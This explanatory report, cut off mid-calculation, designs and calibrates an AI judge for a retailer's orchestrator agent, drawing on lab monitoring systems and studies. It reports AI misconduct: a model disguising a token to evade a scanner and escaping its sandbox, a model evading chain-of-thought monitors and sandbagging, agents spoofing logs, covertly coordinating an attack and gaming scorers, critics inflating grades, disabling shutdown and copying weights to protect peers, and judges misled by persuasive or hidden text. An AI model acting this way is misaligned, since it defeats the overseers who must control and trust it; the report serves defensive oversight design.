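Judging every action is slow, and each extra decision is another chance of a false alarm. OpenAI runs its coding agent, Codex, on the principle that low-risk everyday actions should proceed freely and higher-risk ones should stop for review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a command needs no review if it can run inside a sandbox. To act outside the sandbox, the agent must ask for approval, and a separate reviewer agent answers in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.

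Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a similar feature called auto mode. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because programmers can review such edits later. A model called the transcript classifier judges most other actions, including web requests, changes outside the project and the creation of subagents.

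A judge can only catch harmful actions that are sent to it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode had a miss rate of 81%. Many of the risky changes were file edits that bypassed the classifier. The report is second-hand, and because the scenarios were unusually hard, the figure probably overstates the miss rate in ordinary use. Any judge can have this gap, though. If 20% of harmful actions bypassed a judge and it missed 10% of the rest, 28% would get through in total.

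The retailer's 10,000 consequential actions a day already exclude simple lookups. Each consequential action follows from an orchestrator decision about the task, the worker and the credential, so the judge assesses 10,000 decisions a day. It can skip checking a credential that only allows reading a single order, because the enforcement point won't create one with wider access.

### Before the action or afterwards

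Judging a decision before it takes effect can prevent harm, but it delays the decision. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) reports tests in which a single language-model judge typically took between half a second and just over two seconds, and two judges in sequence took about three. At three seconds per decision, one judge could assess 20 decisions a minute, almost three times the retailer's average. A customer waiting for a refund wouldn't notice the delay, but it could matter when a worker is ordering stock in a loop. The retailer therefore lets the orchestrator's pauses take effect immediately and judges them afterwards.

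An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, designed to work alone for long periods, that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, but the model disguised the token and carried on. In another case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published them on a public code site.

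OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

The retailer does both kinds of review. The judge assesses each decision before it takes effect, and a later review covers the full record of each customer request, from the first lookup to the final message. The later review could catch a refund that followed a change of bank details, even if the judge had approved both decisions. It can't recover the money, but it can alert the on-call deputy before the same thing happens again. A company can also check the finished work itself. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) treats automated review of finished code as a complement to monitoring an agent's actions and reasoning.

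### The evidence the judge receives

The retailer could give the judge only the orchestrator's decision, the decision and the request behind it, or the decision, the request and the orchestrator's reasoning. From the decision alone, the judge could tell that a credential for one order and £180 is narrow, but it would need the request to tell whether anybody had asked for a refund. The reasoning might explain an unusual choice, but it might also make a bad one sound sensible.

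Anthropic compared similar options on actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

- With tool calls alone, the classifier had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.
- With the user's messages as well, it could recognise those requests. Anthropic chose this version.
- With the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls added, it performed worse.

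Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and lets the agent's framing influence the verdict less. It published the direction of these differences but not their size. The third version also added two kinds of text at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the results worse.

If the user never mentioned a particular job number, a classifier that doesn't receive tool results can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. The retailer can avoid this problem by giving the judge the same company records that ordinary software copies onto the finance team's approval screen. Similarly, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that the classifier now receives facts about the code's destination, such as whether it is public or private, and about unsaved work that a command might destroy.

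*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks whether each action a browsing agent proposes serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, never the unfiltered web page.

Delegation creates a further difficulty because the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's record. A judge that read only that record would treat the task as authorised by the user. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the orchestrator delegates, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It runs the classifier again when the subagent finishes, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it. The first check can block the task, but the second only attaches a warning to the results. The retailer's judge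 similarly has to compare each task with the customer's request and the managers' policy, because comparing a worker's action with the orchestrator's instruction would only show that the worker had obeyed.

### Persuasive and malicious text

Anything a language model reads can influence its verdict, including text written for that purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note, for example, that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The agent under review may sway a judge with a convincing justification, whether or not it intends to deceive. An outsider may also plant text in a web page, file or message in the hope that the judge will read it.

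Ge wrote 30 tool calls intended to mislead a judge. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, stopped half of them, and two Alibaba models each stopped 63%. The same models had stopped at least 93% of ordinary attacks. Thirty cases are too few for precise rates, but the drop is large. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attackers found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system to ever offer firm guarantees.

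Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded under Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. The Claude result is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's judge works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even without it. The OpenAI figures suggest that the reviewer and the sandbox together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

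The most direct way to protect the judge is to withhold untrusted text from it, as Anthropic and Google do. The agent still has to read that text, though, and might then propose a harmful action that looks ordinary. Anthropic therefore has a separate model scan what the agent reads and add a warning to anything suspicious. Google Cloud says the critic instantly vetoes the action if an attack tries to hijack the agent. Parker is more cautious, calling such attacks an open challenge and the critic one of several layers.

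The retailer's position is harder than Anthropic's in one respect, because its requests come from strangers. A programmer who uses Claude Code is normally trustworthy, so the classifier can rely on their messages, but a customer's letter may be both a genuine request and an attack. The retailer can have customers fill in a form with the order number, a reason from a fixed list and a choice between a refund and a replacement. The judge receives those fields but not the letter. It may then miss an unusual circumstance that only the letter mentions, so anyone who reviews an objection gets the letter too.

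### Reading the orchestrator's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and these steps can reveal an intention that the actions hide. The model that disguised its access token stated in its reasoning, and in comments to the user, that it was trying to get past the scanner. Anthropic regards monitoring of reasoning as a complement to its classifier, which may still block an action by a model whose reasoning hides its intentions.

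That second safeguard has become weaker for at least one leading model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model's system card, a technical report published with the model, as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. According to Forkast, the measure of control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

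These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and considers it better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. That may well reflect better behaviour, but if the monitor relied on written reasoning, a model that revealed less would also receive fewer flags.

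The retailer can use the orchestrator's reasoning as evidence against a decision but not in favour of it. The main judge doesn't receive the reasoning, so the orchestrator can't use it to argue for approval. A separate monitor reads it and can raise an objection but can't withdraw one. For example, a person reviews the decision if the orchestrator writes that it is splitting a refund to stay under £100, but a statement that everything complies with the policy has no effect.

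### Criteria

Anthropic's instructions to its classifier have a fixed template and three parts that users can edit, which cover what to trust, what to block and what to allow as an exception. By default, there are more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources and bypassing review. The classifier checks these rules, then the exceptions, and finally whether the user authorised the action. It has to judge what an action would do, whatever the agent calls it. It also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. A request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), for example, doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Anthropic has since added a class of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should block even when the user asks for them.

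The retailer's judge has five criteria:

- The customer or a standing order from the managers asked for this result. A question about whether a refund is possible doesn't count.
- The company's records support the claim.
- The credential grants no more access than the task requires.
- The instructions ask for nothing outside the worker's role.
- The evidence is complete enough to apply the other four.

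Each criterion comes with examples, including near misses. For instance, a credential that covers one order but lasts a day would fail the third criterion, because the payment takes a few minutes. An instruction to "be fair to the customer" would give the judge nothing to compare with the records.

The first criterion may be the hardest to apply. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed, such as earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The retailer can avoid some of these mistakes by using ordinary software for part of the check. The enforcement point can require a refund request from the customer for the same order, so the judge only has to decide whether that request covers what the orchestrator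 proposes.

### Verdicts and appeals

The judge returns "no objection", "objection" or "not enough evidence", with the criterion it applied and a one-sentence reason. "No objection" doesn't authorise anything, because the enforcement point still applies its own limits. Similarly, OpenAI says Auto-review replaces the person who reviews a request but doesn't turn on network access or expand where the agent may write.

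In the laboratories' systems, an agent can usually try something else after a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex continues and finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Chrome's agent can return control to the user after repeated failures. Many false alarms therefore do little harm, because the agent only has to try again.

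Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If the judge misses a harmful request 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 27% with three attempts (1 − 0.9³) and 88% with 20. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower, but the retailer still allows only one retry. The orchestrator may withdraw a decision and propose a narrower one, such as a credential for one order instead of ten. A person reviews the original objection either way.

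A finance approver decides objections to the judge's decisions about refunds, and the security manager decides those about credentials and access. The orchestrator can't appeal by arguing with the judge. The operations manager can't overrule the judge alone, because they are responsible for keeping the orchestrator's work moving. Customers can also appeal to a member of staff who hasn't handled their case. Anyone who overrules the judge records the reason, which gives the retailer a known case for later testing.

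### What the laboratories have measured

| System | What it judges | What it receives | Published error rates | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode | Higher-risk coding actions and handoffs between agents | User's messages, tool calls and, more recently, some facts about the code | False alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real calls; missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic leaks | No rates for handoffs |
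| OpenAI's Auto-review | Coding actions outside the sandbox | The request, the user's intent, the environment and the security policy | Approved 99.1% of real requests; missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of selected hidden-instruction attacks | No miss rate on real traffic; no view of actions inside the sandbox |
| OpenAI's long-session monitor | Whole sessions | The full sequence of actions | None | Both error rates |
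| Google's User Alignment Critic | Each proposed browser action | Metadata about the action and the user's goal | None | Both error rates |

The table contains no error rate for an orchestrator's decisions to delegate work or grant access. Anthropic's handoff check comes closest, but the company has published no separate results for it.

The other rates have limits too. Anthropic's 17% is nine actions out of 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. OpenAI measured approvals on requests that users had approved, and users may approve requests they haven't read carefully. Its 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of attack, and the rate was 9.8% with destructive deletions and tampering included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious.

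OpenAI tested its long-session monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated every miss as low severity. In one of these misses, the model ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference favours the judge, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

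### How many flags are correct

Suppose 10 of the retailer's 10,000 daily decisions are harmful. The judge has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 9 harmful decisions and also flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. Of roughly 109 flags, 9 are correct:

9 / (9 + 99.9) = 8.3%

In general, if a fraction *π* of decisions is harmful, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

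*π*(1 − *m*) / [*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*]

Reducing the miss rate to zero would raise this share only to 9.1%. To make half the flags correct, the retailer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

Reviewing 109 flags a day at three minutes each would take nearly five and a half hours, but the larger risk is reviewer fatigue. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one routine permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

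The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to care. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. A finance approver reviewing real payments would probably do better than the testers, but the decline over a session is still a reason not to send people more than a hundred flags a day when only nine matter.

### Adding a second stage

A second judge can recheck just the decisions the first one flagged. Suppose it keeps 95% of the flags on harmful decisions and removes 90% of the flags on acceptable ones. On an average day, 8.55 harmful decisions and about 10 acceptable ones remain flagged, so 46% of the remaining flags are correct. People then have about 19 flags to review, which takes just under an hour.

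The second stage adds 0.45 missed decisions a day, or about 164 a year, but saves people four and a half hours of review a day, or about ten hours for each additional miss. Saving ten hours is worth missing a £30 refund, but not the disclosure of a thousand customers' addresses. The retailer therefore sends flags about large payments and customer data straight to a person, and uses the second stage for the rest.

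Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives an immediate yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same evidence again, reasoning before it decides. The second stage reduced the false alarm rate on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on real overeager actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on synthetic data leaks. It removed about 95% of false alarms and kept 89% of the correct flags on overeager actions and 96% of those on leaks. The retailer's assumed figures are therefore plausible, though perhaps optimistic for overeager actions. With Anthropic's 0.4% false alarm rate and 17% miss rate, the retailer would have about 48 flags a day, of which 17% would be correct.

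Ge tested two-stage judging with different models. The test set has 1,081 tool calls (504 acceptable and 577 malicious), in Chinese and in machine-translated English. Each judge received the task and the proposed call, and answered "allow" or "block" with a short reason. The table leaves out 160 calls involving plug-ins, which Ge analysed separately. Each cell gives the Chinese result first, then the English.

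| Judge | Malicious calls intercepted | False alarm rate | Correct flags if 1% of calls are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5%, 95.0% | 34.1%, 23.7% | 2.8%, 3.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0%, 95.4% | 3.2%, 12.3% | 22.7%, 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 91.9%, 92.6% | 1.9%, 6.7% | 32.8%, 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 95.6%, 94.7% | 6.0%, 9.7% | 13.9%, 9.0% |

Qwen3.5-9B blocked too many acceptable calls to work alone, but adding a second judge made it much more useful. Most flags would still be false if 1% of calls were malicious. At the retailer, where 0.1% of decisions are harmful, the best pair's Chinese rates would produce about 200 flags a day, and fewer than 5% of them would be correct.

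Ge calculated the two-stage error rates afterwards by combining each model's separate verdicts. GPT-4o-mini had also generated the test cases, which may have made them easier for it to judge. The better judges intercepted only 75 to 94% of malicious plug-in calls, in which an apparently useful tool also does something it hasn't declared. In a separate run of 100 cases, a complete system with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge blocked 96% of malicious calls and 16% of acceptable ones.

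A second stage helps only if it corrects the first stage's mistakes. Finding out whether two models tend to make the same mistakes requires a separate test.

### Calibrating the judge

The retailer has to measure its judge's miss rate and false alarm rate on its own decisions, because another company's 10% miss rate may not apply to it. It should start with known cases. Suppose it collects 200 harmful decisions from past incidents, overruled decisions and invented examples, along with 2,000 acceptable ones. If the judge misses 20 of the harmful decisions, its miss rate is probably between 7% and 15%. If it flags 20 of the acceptable ones, its false alarm rate is probably between 0.65% and 1.5%, which means 65 to 154 false alarms a day.

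The retailer should hold back some of these cases while it adjusts the criteria. Otherwise it might write rules that fit the cases it has seen but fail on new ones. Anthropic took this precaution when it hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks and kept another private. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the private attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

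Known cases leave out the mistakes nobody has noticed, so people also have to review a sample of live decisions, including those the judge didn't flag. Finding a miss this way takes a lot of work. The judge leaves about 9,891 decisions a day unflagged, and on average one of them is harmful. A reviewer who read 200 of them at random each day would find a harmful one about every 50 days.

Missed harmful decisions are easier to find among the flags that the second stage removed. About one in 200 of these is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 unflagged decisions. The second stage removes about 90 flags a day, and reading 20 of them daily would uncover a miss about every ten days. At a minute per item, reading both samples would take less than four hours a day.

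To estimate the overall miss rate, the retailer has to scale each sample up to the group it came from. Over 100 days, the results might look like this:

| Group | Decisions | Reviewed | Harmful decisions found | Estimated total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that reached a person | 1,854 | 1,854 | 855 | 855 |
| Flags the second stage removed | 9,036 | 2,000 | 10 | 45 |
| Decisions with no flag | 989,110 | 20,000 | 2 | 99 |

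The estimated miss rate is (45 + 99) / 999, or about 14%. Most of that estimate depends on two decisions. By chance, there could easily have been one or five, which would have made the estimate about 10% or 25%. The retailer should report this range alongside the 14% and use the known cases to narrow it.

This depends on the reviewers being right, and Anthropic's study of testers suggests that hurried people are a poor standard. The reviewers need the full record and enough time, and they shouldn't know whether the judge flagged the decision. Two of them should assess some of the same cases independently. If they disagree about one case in five, the criteria probably need rewriting before anyone concludes that the judge is at fault. Later complaints and disputed payments can also reveal mistakes that both reviewers missed.

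The retailer reruns the judge on the known cases whenever it changes the judge's model, criteria or evidence, and adds each newly discovered mistake to the set. OpenAI similarly built tests from real failures of its long-running model, and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

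## Testing whether the judge's errors are independent

A judge that misses 10% of harmful decisions on average could still miss most of the ones the orchestrator makes. This happens when the two have correlated errors, meaning they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. A language-model judge is especially prone to this, because it may have learned from much the same text as the orchestrator and may read the same records.

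### What correlation does to the miss rate

Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach the retailer, such as claims for damage that never happened. The orchestrator wrongly approves 50 of them (5%) by assigning the payment, and the judge would miss 10% if it assessed all 1,000. If the errors are independent, the judge also misses 10% of those 50, so five harmful requests get past both.

The general formula is:

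P(both) = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *p* is the orchestrator's error rate, *q* is the judge's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the joint failure rate if the errors were independent, and the second is the excess over that rate. The formula follows from the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes, where *r* is the excess divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

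With a correlation of 0.4, the result is 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.065 = 0.031, so about 31 harmful requests in 1,000 get past both.

| Correlation (*r*) | Requests past both, per 1,000 | Judge's miss rate on the orchestrator's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 18 | 36% |
| 0.4 | 31 | 62% |
| 0.69 | 50 | 100% |

The correlation can't exceed 0.69 with these error rates, because at that point the judge misses all 50 of the orchestrator's wrong approvals and adds no protection. Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the number that get through. The last column matters more than the judge's average, since the judge's misses do no harm on requests the orchestrator has already refused.

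### Five kinds of separation

A company might call its judge independent because the judge runs as a separate instance (a running copy of a model), uses a different model, comes from a different developer, reads different evidence or answers to a different manager. Two different models always run as separate instances, but otherwise any of these separations can exist without the others.

| What is separate | An example in which little else is | What can still go wrong |
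|---|---|---|
| Instance | A second copy of the orchestrator's model reads the same log in a new session | Both copies misread the same clause of the returns policy |
| Model | The judge is a smaller model from the same developer | Both learned the same mistake from shared training data |
| Developer | Two companies adapt the same freely available model | Both products accept the same misleading wording |
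| Evidence | The orchestrator checks its own refund against the courier's records | It repeats its original mistake when it reads them |
| Management | The head of finance runs a copy of the orchestrator's model on the same log | Nobody can pressure finance to approve, but the model's mistakes remain |

Suppose an attacker alters the retailer's delivery record to show that the courier dropped the coffee machine. The orchestrator runs on an Anthropic model, the judge runs on an OpenAI model, and they have different managers. Both still approve the refund, because the record would justify it if it were genuine. A more capable judge would probably do no better, but ordinary software could detect the forgery by fetching the courier's own record and comparing the two.

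Agents can falsify the logs that a judge reads. During the OpenAI test that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents learned to make the record of a run show one command while the system carried out another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found such entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). In one, the agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the false entries they found were small trials, though they could not rule out subtler ones. Setting up the trick left visible traces, so a judge that read the whole transcript might have noticed it. A judge from any company would have had false evidence if it read only the later entries.

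The investigation was only partly independent. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplied their data and could redact non-public information. They also relied heavily on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though about 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing without question, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

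They partly compensated by taking 100 random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. This showed that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The retailer could likewise compare its log with its bank statement, since a refund that appears in only one needs an explanation.

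### Different models, similar mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so choosing a judge from another developer may not make its errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a second leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

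Sharing a developer raised this agreement by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on the second leaderboard. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13 points on Helm and five on the second leaderboard. A company that chooses two leading models from rival developers may therefore get less diversity than it expects. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

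Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will give the same correct answer and both will count as wrong. That would make accurate models look more alike in their errors than they are.

The percentages measure how often the models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They are also not values of *r*, which depends on how often both are wrong on the same case. If the only options are to approve or refuse, two wrong answers on the same case are always identical.

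A measure called error consistency comes closer to what the retailer needs:

*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will match on 82% of cases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model assigns to each option.

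They then tested whether judges favour similar models. Each of 39 models answered 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of the answers from a large Llama model from Meta. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% to 41%. Excluding the orchestrator's own model from judging would not alone remove this bias.

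Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities increased. Both studies predate today's leading models and used exam questions rather than decisions about credentials or refunds. They are good evidence that choosing a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee different mistakes, but the retailer can't use them to determine how strongly its own two models' errors correlate.

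### Leniency towards a model's own work

Research on self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, gives another reason not to let an orchestrator judge itself. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to self-preference. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work that qualifies the finding. One study traced the preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text they find predictable, even when they didn't write it. Another found that the preference extends to related models. A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so the preference alone doesn't prove bias.

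Khullar and colleagues avoided that last problem by comparing ratings of the same action in different parts of a conversation. In the baseline version, a user presented the action in a new session and asked the model to rate it. In the other versions, the action appeared as the model's own output, and the model rated it in the same response or in answer to a follow-up question. They tested ten models on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks.

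When models wrote repairs to real software and rated them in a new session, their ratings separated working repairs from failing ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where chance would give 0.5. The score fell to 0.92 when they rated the repair in answer to a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when they rated it in the same response. In another test, instructions hidden in the code had led the model to write an insecure repair. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve that repair when reviewing it as its own output. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action.

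Telling a model in a new session that it had written the code typically changed its score by less than half a point out of ten. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias, which seems to come mostly from where the action appears in the conversation.

An ordinary test could easily miss this problem. When the monitor rated another model's code, it scored 0.99 even in the formats that had made it lenient towards its own code. A company that tested its monitor on prepared examples would therefore overestimate how well the monitor reviews its own work.

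The tasks were short, so the size of the bias in a long working session is unknown. Judging in a new session largely avoids it. The retailer's judge already works this way, because it receives a copy of each decision. Having the orchestrator confirm at the end of each task that it followed the policy might save money, but it would bring back the bias. A new session can't remove misunderstandings that two copies of one model share.

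### Judges that protect another model

A judge could also detect a fault and fail to report it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acting as a critic would protect a peer model from shutdown. In one scenario, the critic graded a financial report under company guidelines. The figures showed steady losses, so the correct grade was a C, which would trigger the peer's shutdown. The critic had no instructions to protect the peer, only information about their past work together, such as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

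All eight models protected the peer in some tests. Their methods included inflating scores, disabling the shutdown setting and copying the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Rates varied widely between conditions and reached as high as 99%. The models protected cooperative peers more often, but also protected uncooperative ones. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some critics appeared to grade accurately when they seemed to be observed, then altered the scores when they seemed not to be.

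The research group's newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly* (Berkeley RDI, 2026), warns that a monitor with this tendency might be reluctant to flag failures or recommend shutdown. It also says that the term "peer-preservation" describes observed behaviour and does not imply consciousness or genuine intent.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a later replication on the forum LessWrong, supports the finding but suggests the 99% figure is less general. Most results across five of the models went in the same direction as the originals, but the replication could not confirm the effect's size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter's team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, so Google may have altered the model. More reasoning increased the behaviour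 in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the critics did not protect the employee significantly more or less than the AI peer. This makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation. The critics may instead have been reluctant to cause a severe outcome for anyone, although the replication didn't establish the cause.

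Some Claude models refused the task and objected to the shutdown. A refusal delays the work, but people can see it and assign another reviewer, whereas an inflated score may go unnoticed.

The retailer can reduce the risk by having the judge assess one decision at a time, with no memory of past cooperation, no access to settings and no information about what happens to an orchestrator that draws too many objections. To test whether knowing the consequences changes the judge's verdicts, the retailer could give it the same 200 harmful decisions twice, adding a warning the second time that repeated objections will lead the company to retire the orchestrator. A rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% would be strong evidence that the warning affected the verdicts, but a rise to 12% could easily be chance.

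### Whether agents report one another

The events at OpenAI in July 2026 provide evidence from a setting that was not designed to test loyalty between agents. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

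Wijk and colleagues traced much of this to impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the permitted method can't work on about 30 to 40% of the targets. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to find out how the scorer worked. On 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board took part in the attack.

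Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. Yet a search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to other agents' behaviour, and none of those agents did. According to the analysis, this was because agents did not treat reporting as part of their task, they found no obvious way to reach a person, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

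Agents occasionally restrained one another. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account the group had broken into. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first dropped the idea. At least one agent refused to join the attack.

OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks, not the job of overseeing other agents, and one researcher said they had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. Their silence therefore doesn't show that a judge whose job is to report an orchestrator's misconduct would fail to do so. It is more relevant to the retailer's workers, which have other jobs and might come across such misconduct.

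The number of silent agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased research model, so their behaviour was closer to one model's response repeated many times than to 1,200 independent decisions. If the retailer's 40 workers all run on one model, they too may all stay silent.

The retailer could instruct its workers to report improper requests and give them a tool for doing so. The reports must go directly to the security manager, not through the orchestrator. The retailer could test this by having the orchestrator send each worker a plainly improper instruction, then counting how many workers report it. During the test, the enforcement point would be set to block any resulting action. Workers will also report some proper instructions by mistake, which adds to the alerts that people have to read.

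### Estimating the correlation from labelled cases

The retailer can estimate *r* by testing both systems on the same harmful cases. Suppose it runs the orchestrator on 200 of them and records which ones the orchestrator approves. It then has the judge assess an approval of every case, including those the orchestrator refused. This requires a test because in live use the judge receives only approvals the orchestrator made.

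| | Judge catches it | Judge misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator refuses | 176 | 14 | 190 |
| Orchestrator approves | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

If the errors were independent, the judge would miss about one of the ten wrong approvals. It missed six. The correlation is the difference between the two diagonal products, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

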